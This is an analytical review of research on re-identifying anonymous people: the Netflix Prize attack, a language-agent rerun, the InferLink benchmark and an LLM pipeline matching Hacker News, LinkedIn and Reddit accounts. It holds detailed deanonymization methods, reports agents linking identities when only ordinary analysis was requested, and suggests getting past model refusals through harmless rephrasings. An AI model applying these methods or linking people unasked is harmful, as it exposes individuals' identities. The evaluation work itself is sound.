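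Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a general bound for a simpler version of the algorithm. The number of attributes an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. For 480,189 records, a 1% chance of error, and wrong records less than about half similar to the target, the bound is 26 films. For 1,000 records it is 17. Eight films were enough in practice because the data are sparse, meaning that most subscribers have no close neighbour. Datta, Sharma and Sinha later proved, in *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions*, that a variant of the algorithm succeeds when the data and the trace have certain properties.

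Narayanan and Shmatikov also ran a much smaller test with traces from outside Netflix, using the public ratings of about 50 Internet Movie Database users. The algorithm found very strong matches for two of them, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody could confirm the two matches, although chance is a very unlikely explanation for such large gaps. The percentages in the table therefore apply to simulated traces of people who are known to be in the data.

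### The rerun with language agents

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with language agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They drew pools of 1,000 users and gave each agent a trace of two to eight films. They shifted each rating by one star half the time and each date by up to 21 days, and repeated the procedure on three samples. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, where they could write and run programs but could not access the web.

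Two films are the hardest case and the most informative one. The 2008 algorithm could find 99% of records among 480,189 with eight films, so with eight films and 1,000 records any sensible method should do well. These are the results with two films:

| Method | Records identified |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% |
| Classical baseline, better setting | 60.2% |
| Classical baseline, setting quoted in the abstract | 56.0% |
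| Claude 4.5 | 53.3% (± 19.2) |

According to the abstract, agents identify 79.2% of people against 56.0% for the baseline, but this is true only of GPT-5. Claude 4.5 scored below both settings of the baseline, though its results varied so much that its true score could be well above or well below them. If the 19.2 points of variation are a standard deviation over the three samples, the standard error is about 11 points.

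The setting in the abstract also handicaps the baseline. The baseline accepts a date only if it lies within 14 days of the date in the trace, but the experimenters had shifted the dates by up to 21 days. If every whole number of days from −21 to +21 is equally likely, 14 of the 43 possible shifts fall outside the tolerance, so the baseline rejects about a third of the true dates. This mismatch does the most damage with two films, the case that the abstract reports, because the right record then fails at least one of its date checks 55% of the time. With eight films, the right record fails two or three checks on average but still passes five or six, which is usually enough.

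A better date tolerance raised the algorithm's score by 4.2 points, but GPT-5 remained 19 points ahead, so the poor tolerance alone doesn't explain the gap.

A comparison with the 2008 results suggests that the baseline may have had other weaknesses. Searching 1,000 records instead of 480,189 reduces the evidence needed by about 8.9 bits. The extra noise removes at most about 1.5 bits per film from the ratings and roughly 2.6 bits per film from the dates (43 possible shifts instead of 7), or about 8 bits for two films. By this rough sum, the new task is about as hard as finding a subscriber in the full data from two films with dates within 3 days. The original algorithm succeeded at that 68% of the time, while the baseline succeeded at the new task 56.0% or 60.2% of the time. This suggests that the baseline would have benefited from the kind of tuning that Narayanan and Shmatikov recommended,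 but the evidence is weak because the pools may have contained less distinctive users.

The gap test can also unfairly lower a baseline's score. If every target is in the pool, a program that sometimes declares "no match" forgoes guesses that would often have been right, while an agent that always guesses gets credit for them. A fair comparison would score both on their best guess, or let both abstain and count their false matches.

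### The best score that any matcher can reach

In an experiment like this one, the experimenters create the noise themselves, so they can write down the best matcher exactly and don't need to argue about which classical method is strongest.

Suppose that the experimenter picks the target at random from the pool, then picks the films at random from those the target has rated, and then adds the noise. For any candidate record, one can calculate the probability that this procedure would have produced the trace. Each film contributes two factors:

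- For the rating, 1/2 if the stars agree, 1/4 if they differ by one, and 0 if they differ by more. (This assumes that shifts up and down are equally likely, and ignores what happens at one and five stars.)
- For the date, 1/43 if it lies within 21 days, and 0 otherwise.

A film that the candidate never rated contributes a factor of 0. The candidate's likelihood is the product of all the factors divided by the number of ways to choose that many films from the candidate's history, which is n(n − 1)/2 for two films and a history of n. The division is needed because a longer history is less likely to yield any particular set of films. Every candidate was equally likely to be the target at the start, so the probability that a candidate is the target is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods in the pool.

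This is the match weight of Fellegi and Sunter with the noise model in place of the m-probability. The u-probability drops out because the chance that an unrelated person would produce the trace is the same for every record. It would matter if the target might be missing from the pool. The rarity weights drop out for a similar reason. Every remaining candidate has rated all the films in the trace, so a rare film helps by leaving fewer candidates.

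As an example, take a trace of two equally common films and three candidates who have each rated 60 films.

| Candidate | First film | Second film | Films within one star and 14 days | 2008 score, in units of the weight | Probability of being the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same stars, 18 days off | same stars, 5 days off | 1 | 3.40 | 67% |
| B | one star off, 3 days off | same stars, 6 days off | 2 | 3.24 | 33% |
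| C | same stars, 2 days off | same stars, 40 days off | 1 | 3.20 | 0% |

A program that counts films within 14 days picks B and is wrong two times out of three. The 2008 score picks A, the best choice, but ranks C close behind. C can't be the target, because the noise never exceeds 21 days. The 2008 score also ignores the length of the history. If B had rated 30 films instead of 60, B would be the more likely target, at 67%, but the 2008 score would still pick A.

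No matcher that uses the same evidence can beat the likelihood rule on average. When a matcher names a record for a trace, its chance of being right is the probability in the last column for that record, and the likelihood rule always names the record with the highest probability. An agent may do better on a few traces by luck, but not over many.

This holds for a language model of any ability, because nothing it knows about films can help. The candidate's record already states what they watched and how many stars they gave it, and the noise has nothing to do with taste, so it doesn't help to know that someone who liked one Japanese horror film would probably like another. Memory of the Netflix data from training can't help either, because the agent already has the complete records, so leakage is a small worry here. But the experiment also can't show the most distinctive ability of language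 models, which is to use evidence that can't be put into a formula.

Ko and colleagues do not report the likelihood rule's score, so GPT-5's margin over the best classical method is unknown. If that method has the right noise model and prior, GPT-5 can't beat it on average, but we don't know how far short it falls, if at all.

For a rough estimate, suppose that a fifth of the pool has rated each of the two films, that an unrelated user's date falls within the 43-day window one time in 20, and that the stars are close enough three times in four. An unrelated user would then match on both films about once in 18,000 cases, so on average 0.06 of the 999 wrong records would pass. A random choice among the records that pass would be right about 97% of the time. But people often rate popular films together in one sitting, so more wrong records may pass than this estimate suggests. With ten times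 as many, a random choice would be right about 77% of the time, and the likelihood rule a little more often. GPT-5's 79.2% could therefore be almost the best possible result, or nearly 20 points below what a short program would achieve. Running that program on the same traces would take minutes and would show which is true.

A real attacker doesn't know the noise, and a method that has to estimate it will do somewhat worse than the ceiling. The agent doesn't know the noise either, so a fair test should give both of them a description of it, or neither. Likelihoods have already been used to link records. *Linking Users Across Domains with Location Data* (Riederer, Kim and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that calculates how probable it is that one person produced two sets of location records, and reports that it outperformed other matching algorithms on the same data. The 2008 algorithm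 is no longer the strongest classical baseline.

### When the agent writes the matching program

An agent that can execute code can write and run a program to score all 1,000 records and then report the best match, instead of comparing the records by reading them. It may even write the 2008 algorithm or the likelihood rule, since a model could know both from its training. Comparing an agent with an algorithm may then mean comparing two algorithms, one that the researchers wrote and one that the agent wrote during the test.

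If GPT-5 did this, the 79.2% measures how well it chooses and implements a statistical method. That skill is useful to an attacker, but it differs from the ability to weigh scattered clues as an investigator would. Relying on a program would also explain how a model can do well on one sample and badly on another, because one poor decision, such as too strict a date tolerance, affects every trace the program scores. This may have happened to Claude 4.5, but that is a guess.

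Researchers can test this in simple ways. They can save the programs that the agents write and run them on new traces without the agents. If a saved program does as well as the agent did, the agent adds nothing to accuracy after writing the program. They can also run the agents without code execution and compare the results with the classical method's on pools small enough for the agents to read. Finally, they can give a competent programmer an hour to do the same task, which is closest to the comparison an attacker would make.

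On their project page, Ko and colleagues emphasise the saving in labour rather than the margin. They say agents reached high success rates "without any bespoke engineering", whereas earlier linkage attacks had needed expertise and laborious handmade heuristics. That claim doesn't depend on GPT-5 beating a well-made program.

A measurement would strengthen the claim. The 2008 algorithm has been public for 18 years and fits on a page, so using it today means finding it, implementing it and tuning two or three constants. That might take a programmer an afternoon. Until recently it was a real obstacle for people who can't program, and a timed, controlled trial with such people could show how much of that obstacle an agent removes.

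### InferLink: two small tables and one shared person

The Netflix data test whether agents can link records when someone asks them to. Ko and colleagues built a second benchmark, InferLink, to see whether agents also link records when nobody asks, and how much the wording of the request matters. (The same paper tries agents on AOL search logs, interview transcripts and chat logs, where there is no fixed pool of candidates.)

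Each test item consists of two invented tables, one of identified people and one of anonymous people. Each table has 10 records and nine attributes, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes. Three of these are broad, such as a product category or the hour someone starts work, and two are rarer and more distinctive, such as an unusual number of refunds or an entry to a restricted area. The other four attributes in each table appear only in that table.

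Ko and colleagues made 20 pairs of tables from personal traits and habits, 20 from times and places, and 20 from a mixture. They tested each pair with three requests, for a total of 180 instances. In the first request, the user asks an ordinary business question that needs both tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second, the user asks for anyone who appears in both tables. In the third, the user specifies one customer and asks for that customer's record in the anonymous table. An agent succeeds if it identifies the shared person at any point in the conversation.

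| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a specified customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

In the first row, where nobody had asked for a link, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to a person in about three-quarters of cases and GPT-5 in about one in eight. The tables are the same in every row, so the differences between rows show the effect of the request, even without a baseline.

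A claim about uplift requires a baseline, and InferLink has none. The obvious candidate is a join, the operation in any database or spreadsheet program that lists the pairs of rows with equal values in chosen columns. There are 100 possible pairs of records, one of them correct. Suppose each of the three broad attributes has three equally common values, and each of the two distinctive ones agrees by chance one time in ten. A wrong pair then agrees on all five with probability 1/27 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,700. The 99 wrong pairs produce 0.04 false matches on average, so if the shared person's values are identical in both tables, the join returns only that person in about 96% of cases. That would be better than GPT-5 and about as good as Claude 4.5.

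The join does worse if the shared person's values differ between the two tables. Ko and colleagues' rules for building the tables allow some realistic mismatch, for instance when two systems use different categories. If the person's records differ on one broad attribute, an exact join finds nothing. Picking the pair with the most agreements is also unreliable, because under the same assumptions an average of 0.92 wrong pairs agree on at least four attributes. With match weights, an average of only 0.26 wrong pairs score at least as well as the true pair. A language model could do better still if it recognises that two differently worded categories mean the same thing. How often that matters in InferLink depends on how many of the 60 pairs of tables contain such mismatches, which running the join would show.

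The scoring also slightly favours the agents, because an agent that first suggests a wrong person and later the right one still succeeds. The success rate therefore doesn't measure precision. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is deliberately simple, and leave cases with near-duplicate people, where false matches would be common, to later work. InferLink is much better evidence of what agents tend to do than of what they can do that a spreadsheet can't.

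### Refusals make capability look lower than it is

A language model may refuse to link two records, which a classical program never does. A benchmark that measures only successes counts a refusal as a failure and so understates the model's ability.

This explains an odd result in InferLink. With the tables of times and places, GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of cases when the user asked for anyone in both tables, but in only 65% when the user specified a customer. The second task should be easier, because it has 10 possible answers instead of 100, but GPT-5 refused 25% of those requests and none of the first kind. Ko and colleagues suggest that combining places and times with a particular person resembles surveillance, which safety training may have taught the model to avoid.

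Each of these percentages comes from 20 cases, so GPT-5 succeeded 13 times, refused five times and failed twice. It succeeded in 87% of the 15 cases it attempted, close to the 90% for the other request. If it had attempted the five it refused, its overall rate would have been between 65% and 90%. An evaluation of capability should report that range, or at least the number of refusals alongside the successes.

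Even this correction is approximate. Claude 4.5 has a success rate of 100% and a refusal rate of 5% on the same set of cases, presumably because it named the person at one point in a conversation and declined at another. Ko and colleagues also count a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines on safety grounds, so a model that withheld effort without declining would count as incapable.

Refusals are not the only way in which willingness can hide ability. No model refused the ordinary analysis, yet GPT-5's rate there was 13%, against 85% when the user asked it to find a match in the same tables. Instructions have an even larger effect. When Ko and colleagues told the agents to protect anonymity, GPT-5's success rate for specified customers fell from 85% to 2% and Claude 4.5's from 98% to 3%. Neither model had become any less able to compare two tables. (Claude 4.5 also became much less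 useful for legitimate work, completing 45% of the tasks instead of 99%, while GPT-5 went only from 87% to 82%.)

The lower figures are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to deploy a model with its safeguards. They can be misleading in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because users can rephrase a request, change the instructions or switch to a model that refuses less. Evaluators usually address this by testing a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for the experts in its biology trial. Outside researchers seldom have access to such versions, but they can ask for the same linkage in several harmless forms, such as removing duplicates from a customer list, and take the highest success rate as the best available estimate of what the model can do.

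## Hacker News, LinkedIn and Reddit: a language-model pipeline against an adapted algorithm

The 2008 algorithm worked on Netflix ratings, which were published as films, stars and dates. It can't process ordinary prose, which makes up most of what people reveal about themselves online. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can link accounts from such prose, and compared them with versions of the 2008 algorithm that they adapted to each dataset. In their best-known test, which matches LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, the language models found about 55% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the adapted algorithm found 0.1%.

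The system in these tests is a language-model pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps in which no model chooses what to do next. Lermen and colleagues themselves call it "non-agentic". They also tried an agent that searches the open web but didn't compare it with an older method, so we can learn little about agents from these results. The pipeline and the algorithm also mostly worked from different evidence, whereas in the Netflix rerun in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, the agent and the algorithm worked from the same traces and the same pool.

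### The four stages

The pipeline follows much the same steps as ordinary record linkage:

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal. This replaces the work of preparing fields.
2. Search: an embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The pipeline retrieves the candidates whose numbers are closest to the query's. This does the job of blocking.
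3. Reason: a language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate. In two of the three datasets, a model then examines the chosen pair more closely, as a clerk would.
4. Calibrate: each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the pipeline abstains when the score is below a threshold.

Lermen and colleagues could run the search with or without the later stages, so they could measure what those stages add. In all the results below, every query has a true match in the candidate pool.

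### LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts

For the first dataset, the team collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. A language model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The pipeline then had to find each person's account among about 89,000, using a shortlist of 100. These are the percentages of people it found at three levels of precision:

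| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

A recall of 0.1% is one person out of 987. The adapted algorithm ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the profiles, about 50 people, which is far better than chance in a pool of 89,000. But it measured confidence by the gap between the best and second-best scores, and that gap hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Even a perfect confidence score would have raised its recall only to 5.1%, so the low recall is mostly due to poor ranking.

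Lermen and colleagues give two figures for the pipeline at 99% precision. Their main table has 45.1% for high effort, but their discussion of pool size has 33.0% for the same pool of 89,000. The figures at 90% precision nearly agree (54.2% and 55.2%), and so do those for search alone at 99% (4.4% and 4.2%).

The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from separate runs. Recall at 99% precision can vary widely between runs because it depends on very few errors. A recall of 45.1% means 445 correct matches and at most four wrong ones, while a recall of 33.0% means 326 correct matches and at most three wrong ones. One or two additional high-confidence mistakes in the second run could account for the whole difference. The published 95% interval of 42.1% to 48.2% doesn't include this variation because it treats the threshold as fixed.

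The 4.4% for embedding search is even more fragile. It represents 43 correct matches and no wrong ones, since one error among fewer than 99 correct matches brings precision below 99%. The tenfold gain from reasoning at 99% precision, from 4.4% to 45.1%, therefore depends partly on where one or two wrong matches happened to fall. The doubling at 90% precision is much more reliable.

### People who discuss films on Reddit

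The second dataset came from Reddit, a site divided into forums called subreddits. The team took 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They split each person's posts into two accounts, one for the main forum and one for the rest, and tested whether the pipeline could match the two. A language model first turned the posts into film reviews with a title, a rating and a date.

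The pipeline found 8.5% of the matches at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. The adapted algorithm found none at 99%. Recall was low because people had mentioned an average of only 2.5 films in both places, and it rose steeply with the number of films in common:

| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
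| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

People with at least five films in common made up 14% of the dataset but about 45% of the matches found at 90% precision. (The news article *LLMs can unmask pseudonymous users at scale with surprising accuracy* (2026) gives the figures for two to four films as those for five to nine, which makes the pipeline look much weaker than it was.)

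### Reddit histories split in time

For the third dataset, the team split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users and discarded a year of comments in the middle, so that the two halves wouldn't cover the same events. Each half had at least 100 comments. The pipeline had to match the earlier halves to the later ones in a pool of 10,000, of which 5,000 belonged to other people.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
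|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search, then a model selects from 15 candidates | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, with matches sorted by confidence | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the last row, a language model compared proposed matches two at a time and judged which was more plausible. The pipeline turned these judgments into ratings, much as chess ratings are computed from game results, and accepted the highest-rated matches.

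### What embeddings, selection and confidence add

The reasoning stage is the easiest to assess, because it works from the shortlist that the embedding search has already produced. On LinkedIn it roughly doubled recall at 90% precision. More reasoning effort didn't improve that result, but it helped at 99% precision and on the films, where it raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%.

However, "reasoning" can mean choosing a better candidate or judging better which choices to trust. On LinkedIn both changed at once, since the search measured confidence by the gap between its two best scores, while the reasoning stage used the model's own confidence rating.

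On the split histories, the embedding search ranked the right person first for about 60% of queries, but its recall at 90% precision was 38.3%, so it often found the right person without a reliable sign that the match was correct. Letting a model choose among the top 15 candidates raised that recall by 9.5 percentage points, and sorting the matches by confidence added another 19.5. This suggests that, on this dataset, language models helped about twice as much by judging which matches to trust as by choosing between candidates.

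On the films, however, the same sorting lowered recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%, probably because a weaker model was re-sorting matches that a stronger one had already rated. Sorting also needs a large batch of queries, so it doesn't help someone looking for one person.

A classical method might also benefit from better confidence scores. The team knew the true status of thousands of pairs and could have used some of them to train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to predict from the scores when the top candidate is right. This would take almost no compute to run and would show how much of the gain from sorting requires a language model.

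The embeddings' contribution is much harder to measure, because the step from the adapted algorithm to the embedding search changes both the matching method and the evidence. That step accounts for 26 points on LinkedIn and 38 on the split histories.

### What the baseline had to work with

| Dataset | Evidence for the adapted algorithm | Evidence for the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | 332 yes-or-no attributes | Free-text summaries |
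| Reddit films | Film titles, inferred ratings and dates | The same, plus text from the reviews |
| Split Reddit histories | Which forums the person posted in | Summaries of the person's comments |

On LinkedIn, the 332 attributes covered programming languages, cities, companies, schools, job roles and seniority. A list this short leaves out most of the world's employers and universities, and is likely to leave out the small ones, which identify people best. If someone's record contains only Python, San Francisco and a senior role, no matching method can pick them out of 89,000 accounts. A free-text summary, however, can include the name of the 20-person company where they worked.

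The adapted algorithm's scoring rule further weakened its performance. It divides the total weight of the attributes two profiles share by the total weight of the attributes in either profile, so it counts a missing attribute as a disagreement. People list their whole career on LinkedIn but mention only parts of it on a forum, so the correct forum account usually lacks most of the attributes in the LinkedIn profile.

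Suppose a LinkedIn profile has 15 attributes of equal weight. The right Hacker News account mentions three attributes, all on the profile. A stranger's account mentions nine, five of which are on the profile.

| Account | Adapted algorithm's score | Match weight in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 3/15 = 0.20 | 3 × 2.85 = 8.5 |
| The stranger's | 5/19 = 0.26 | 5 × 2.85 − 4 × 3.13 = 1.7 |

The adapted algorithm picks the stranger. If nine in ten of the attributes that people mention on the forum also appear on their own LinkedIn profile, and one in eight appear on a stranger's, the match weights strongly favour the right account. The weights ignore attributes that the forum account doesn't mention, as the Fellegi-Sunter model does with missing fields.

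The algorithm also overrates common attributes. An attribute that half of the 89,000 users share counts for more than a fifth as much as one that only ten share. Their match weights would be 1 bit and about 13 bits, respectively.

The film experiment was meant to be the fair comparison, and Lermen and colleagues write that both methods used the same titles, ratings and dates and differed only in how they matched them. But they also write that the pipeline's final check reads the "full profile text", and in their example the model chooses a candidate because both people praise the same actor in the same scene. The adapted algorithm never saw such remarks. In their place it had only a star rating, which a language model had usually guessed from the tone of a comment. Restricting the pipeline to titles, ratings and dates would be easy and would make the comparison fair.

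The film version of the algorithm also differs from the original in a way the team seems to have overlooked. The version that Narayanan and Shmatikov ran on the Netflix data already scored dates and ratings smoothly, although the team says the 2008 method used a hard cut-off, which they replaced with a smooth and "more forgiving" score. The original added the score for the rating to the score for the date. The new version multiplies the two and takes the square root, so a poor match on dates also reduces the credit for a matching rating. If someone gives a film the same rating in two forums 122 days apart, the average distance between two random days in a year, the original formula gives 51% of the maximum score and the new one gives 22%.

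How many matches the algorithm lost because of this depends on how far apart people's comments on the same film usually are. The method also needs retuning for each new dataset, but the appendix on the baselines only lists the new constants and doesn't describe how the team chose them.

The adapted algorithm had the least information on the split histories, where it received only the forums a person had posted in, not what they wrote. The pipeline had the comments, and its filtering model also received the forum each came from. In addition, the algorithm's score is just the sum of the weights of shared forums, so a candidate who posts in many forums tends to score well whoever the target is. This mattered less in the Netflix experiments, where nearly every film in a trace came from the target's own record, but two halves of a person's history a year apart may have far fewer forums in common.

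The abstract compares the pipeline with "the best non-LLM method", but the comparison included only one older method per dataset. On two of the three datasets, a language model had prepared that method's input.

### The baselines in between

At least four established methods fall between an algorithm that uses 332 attributes and a pipeline that applies several language models to summaries.

The simplest baseline is a word-frequency search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. It applies Newcombe's principle to text, and search engines used it long before language models existed. It would miss a match between "backend developer" and "server programmer" but catch the name of a small company. Running it on the same summaries as the embedding search would show what embeddings add. Running it on the original posts as well would show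 what the language model's summaries add.

An analyst could keep the 332 attributes but replace the scoring rule with match weights in the style of Fellegi and Sunter, estimating them from half of the 987 known pairs and testing them on the other half. The analyst could also use the weights to score the 100 accounts on the pipeline's shortlist. This would show whether reading the summaries works better than adding up match weights when both methods start from the same candidates.

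A supervised matcher would go further by learning from known pairs which similarities matter. The split histories suit it best, because anyone with a copy of Reddit's public comments can make more training pairs by splitting more accounts. The benchmark *AuthBench* (2026) cites one example, a 2021 paper by Khan and colleagues on linking accounts with deep metric learning, which trains a neural network to place accounts of the same person close together.

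Stylometry identifies people by how they write, such as how often they use common words and short sequences of letters. It would be of little use on LinkedIn profiles, which contain little prose, but the split histories have at least 100 comments on each side, all from the same site. Lermen and colleagues explain that their method relies more on what people say than on how they say it, whereas authorship research tries to exclude similarity of topic. They also note that a long-running series of authorship competitions used only around 100 authors, compared with their own 10,000 candidates.

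Size alone doesn't rule out stylometry. In *Show HN*, posted in November 2022, the Hacker News user costco (2022) presented a website that takes a username and returns the accounts with the most similar writing. According to costco, it needed "a little bit of Python" and a server rented for $8 a day, and informal enquiries confirmed some of the links it found. This evidence is anecdotal, with no measured precision or recall. But the website covers the same forum as the LinkedIn experiment, and a method this cheap belongs in any comparison with what people could already do.

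Research on linking accounts by their text goes back to at least 2004, when Novak, Raghavan and Tomkins showed that analysing bulletin board posts could link the aliases of the people who wrote them. In *Using Authorship Verification to Mitigate Abuse in Online Communities*, Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt used writing style to find accounts run by the same person.

No published study seems to have run any of these methods on the three datasets. The closest is *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026), which cites the pipeline and runs neural and non-neural stylometric attacks on Reddit posts. It uses the attacks to test a way of rewriting posts to make them harder to link, and it uses its own Reddit collection, so its results can't show how the methods would perform on the three datasets.

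Only Lermen and colleagues can easily run the missing comparisons, because they have released neither their code nor their processed data. They reason that the data describe real people and that the code would make it trivial to attack others, which is a good reason to withhold both. But they could run the comparisons without releasing anything, and the word-frequency search would take perhaps a day. Until somebody runs them, the older methods' best recall on LinkedIn at 90% precision could be close to 0.1% or close to 55%.

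### Is reading the text the real advance?

The authors would answer that a baseline limited to tidy fields is the right one, because such fields were what the older attacks needed. Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a post about the work, explains that the relevant data often exist only as free text, and that using them used to take human investigators who searched and reasoned from clues. In the abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the team adds that earlier work needed structured data or "manual feature engineering", while the pipeline works on raw posts from any platform. (Of the pipeline's three datasets, that abstract leaves out the split Reddit histories.)

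The argument is convincing as a claim about labour. Somebody had to draw up the 332 attributes, and would have to draw up a different list for nurses or musicians. The pipeline also needs instructions about which details to keep, but writing those takes much less work. The authors mostly frame the argument this way too, saying that the models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise and mainly reduce the cost.

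It is less convincing as a claim that only language models can link accounts from raw posts. Text search and stylometry could also work on raw posts, even though the 2008 algorithm can't process them. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of having a language model read the posts. On LinkedIn, a language model extracted the adapted algorithm's attributes from the Hacker News posts, and the algorithm still ranked only 5.1% of the right accounts first. Either the fixed attributes left out too much of the information in the posts, or the scoring rule made poor use of what they kept. Scoring the same attributes with match weights would help to tell which.

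None of this affects the pipeline's own recall. It found more than half of 987 people among 89,000 accounts, and nine out of ten of its answers were correct. That is a substantial capability, however well the older methods could have done.

### Easy targets and remembered answers

Most of the published criticism concerns the people in the tests. When the team posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, titled *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a commenter pointed out that neither the people with linked accounts nor those with split accounts were trying to stay anonymous, so they would have been less careful about what they revealed. A reply said the closest thing to a proper test was the team's separate one on interviews that Anthropic had redacted before publishing. That test used the web-searching agent, so the objection still applies to the pipeline.

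Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall is probably too high for ordinary anonymous accounts, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about other people. Even if that is true, precision would fall. On LinkedIn, the pipeline made about 535 correct matches and 59 wrong ones, for a precision of 90%. If it made only 100 correct matches among more careful people, but still made 59 wrong ones, its precision would be 63%. An attacker could raise the threshold, but that would lower recall further.

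Careful users would also worsen the older methods' results, perhaps by more, because a person who hides their employer and city reveals few of the 332 attributes. The objection therefore weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between methods.

Leakage could affect the comparison, since only the pipeline can benefit from it. Everyone in the LinkedIn test had published the answer on their Hacker News page, where a model could have read it during training. The team suspects that most training data include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They argue that memory alone can't explain the results because more reasoning effort improves them. This is fairly weak evidence, because more effort made no difference on LinkedIn at 90% precision and might also help a model use what it remembers. But the models saw summaries without names or usernames, which would make it hard to recall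 a particular account, so memory probably explains little of the margin. Repeating the test with accounts opened after the models' training ended would show how much memory contributes.

The team also argues that memorization wouldn't reduce the threat, because training data include many social media platforms. That is right for those platforms, but it doesn't help with the comparison, since a match that a model remembers doesn't show how well it weighs evidence.

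A more ordinary leak is an identifier that the clean-up missed. A language model removed direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts under rules that kept employers, colleagues' names and local businesses. If it overlooked the name of someone's own project, the pipeline could match that name to the LinkedIn profile at once, but the adapted algorithm couldn't use it because the project isn't among its 332 attributes. A word-frequency search would also find missed identifiers and show which words produced each match, so the team could remove those identifiers and run both methods again.

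## From a test pool to a population: how pool size and rare matches change the result

In the LinkedIn test, the pipeline searched 89,000 accounts, and everyone it looked for had an account among them. A real attacker would often search a larger pool, and often for people who aren't in it. Both changes lower accuracy, and they can lower it much more for one method than for another. One method's lead over another in a test with 1,000 candidates and a true match for every query is therefore weak evidence of how large its lead would be in a population.

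### Precision when most queries have no match

Lermen and colleagues use three rates to work out how precision depends on the matchable share. Each applies at a particular confidence threshold:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of matchable queries for which the method returns the right record. This is the same as recall.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the fraction of matchable queries for which it returns a wrong record.
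- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the fraction of queries without a match for which it returns any record at all.

If a fraction p of the queries have a match, the method gives p × TPR correct answers per query. It also gives p × FMR wrong answers about people who are in the pool and (1 − p) × FPIR wrong answers about people who aren't. This gives the formula for precision:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + p × FMR + (1 − p) × FPIR)

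Suppose that TPR is 0.50, FMR is 0.05 and FPIR is 0.02, and that someone runs 10,000 queries.

| Queries with a match | Correct answers | Wrong answers, match in pool | Wrong answers, no match in pool | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 50 | 180 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 5 | 198 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 200 | 2% |

The method and its threshold are the same in every row, and so is its recall of 50%.

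This is the effect of prior odds again. The method returns the right record for 50% of matchable queries and some record for 2% of the others, a ratio of 25, or 4.6 bits. When one query in a hundred has a match, the prior odds are 1 to 99, or −6.6 bits. The sum is −2.0 bits, which is odds of about 1 to 4 and a precision of 20%. (The wrong answers about people in the pool are too few here to matter.)

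Pool size affects the prior too. If a fraction p of queries have a match in a pool of N records, a random pair of query and record is a true match with probability p/N. Increasing the pool from 1,000 records to a million therefore lowers the prior by 10 bits, and reducing p from 1 to 0.01 lowers it by another 6.6.

An FPIR of 2% is probably too low in this example. If a method that returns the best-scoring record above a threshold gives a wrong answer to a query that has a match, it will give the same wrong answer when the true match is removed from the pool. For similar people, FPIR should therefore be at least as high as FMR. If both were 5%, precision would be 9% instead of 20% when one query in a hundred has a match.

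A test in which every query has a match can't measure FPIR. The US standards institute NIST avoids this problem in its fingerprint tests by running separate searches for people who are in the database and people who aren't. The LinkedIn test only searched for people who had a match. At 90% precision, it gave wrong answers for about 6% of them. If FPIR were also 6% and one person in a hundred had a Hacker News account, precision would fall to about 8%. An attacker could raise the threshold to restore precision, but nobody has measured how much that would reduce recall.

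### One match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues measured FPIR on the split Reddit histories. They added 5,000 users whose later comments were not in the pool of 10,000, and used the formula to calculate recall at 90% precision for many matchable shares. They report recall of at least 9% even when only one query in 10,000 has a match. This result covers the simpler versions of the pipeline. The strongest version ranks queries against each other, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

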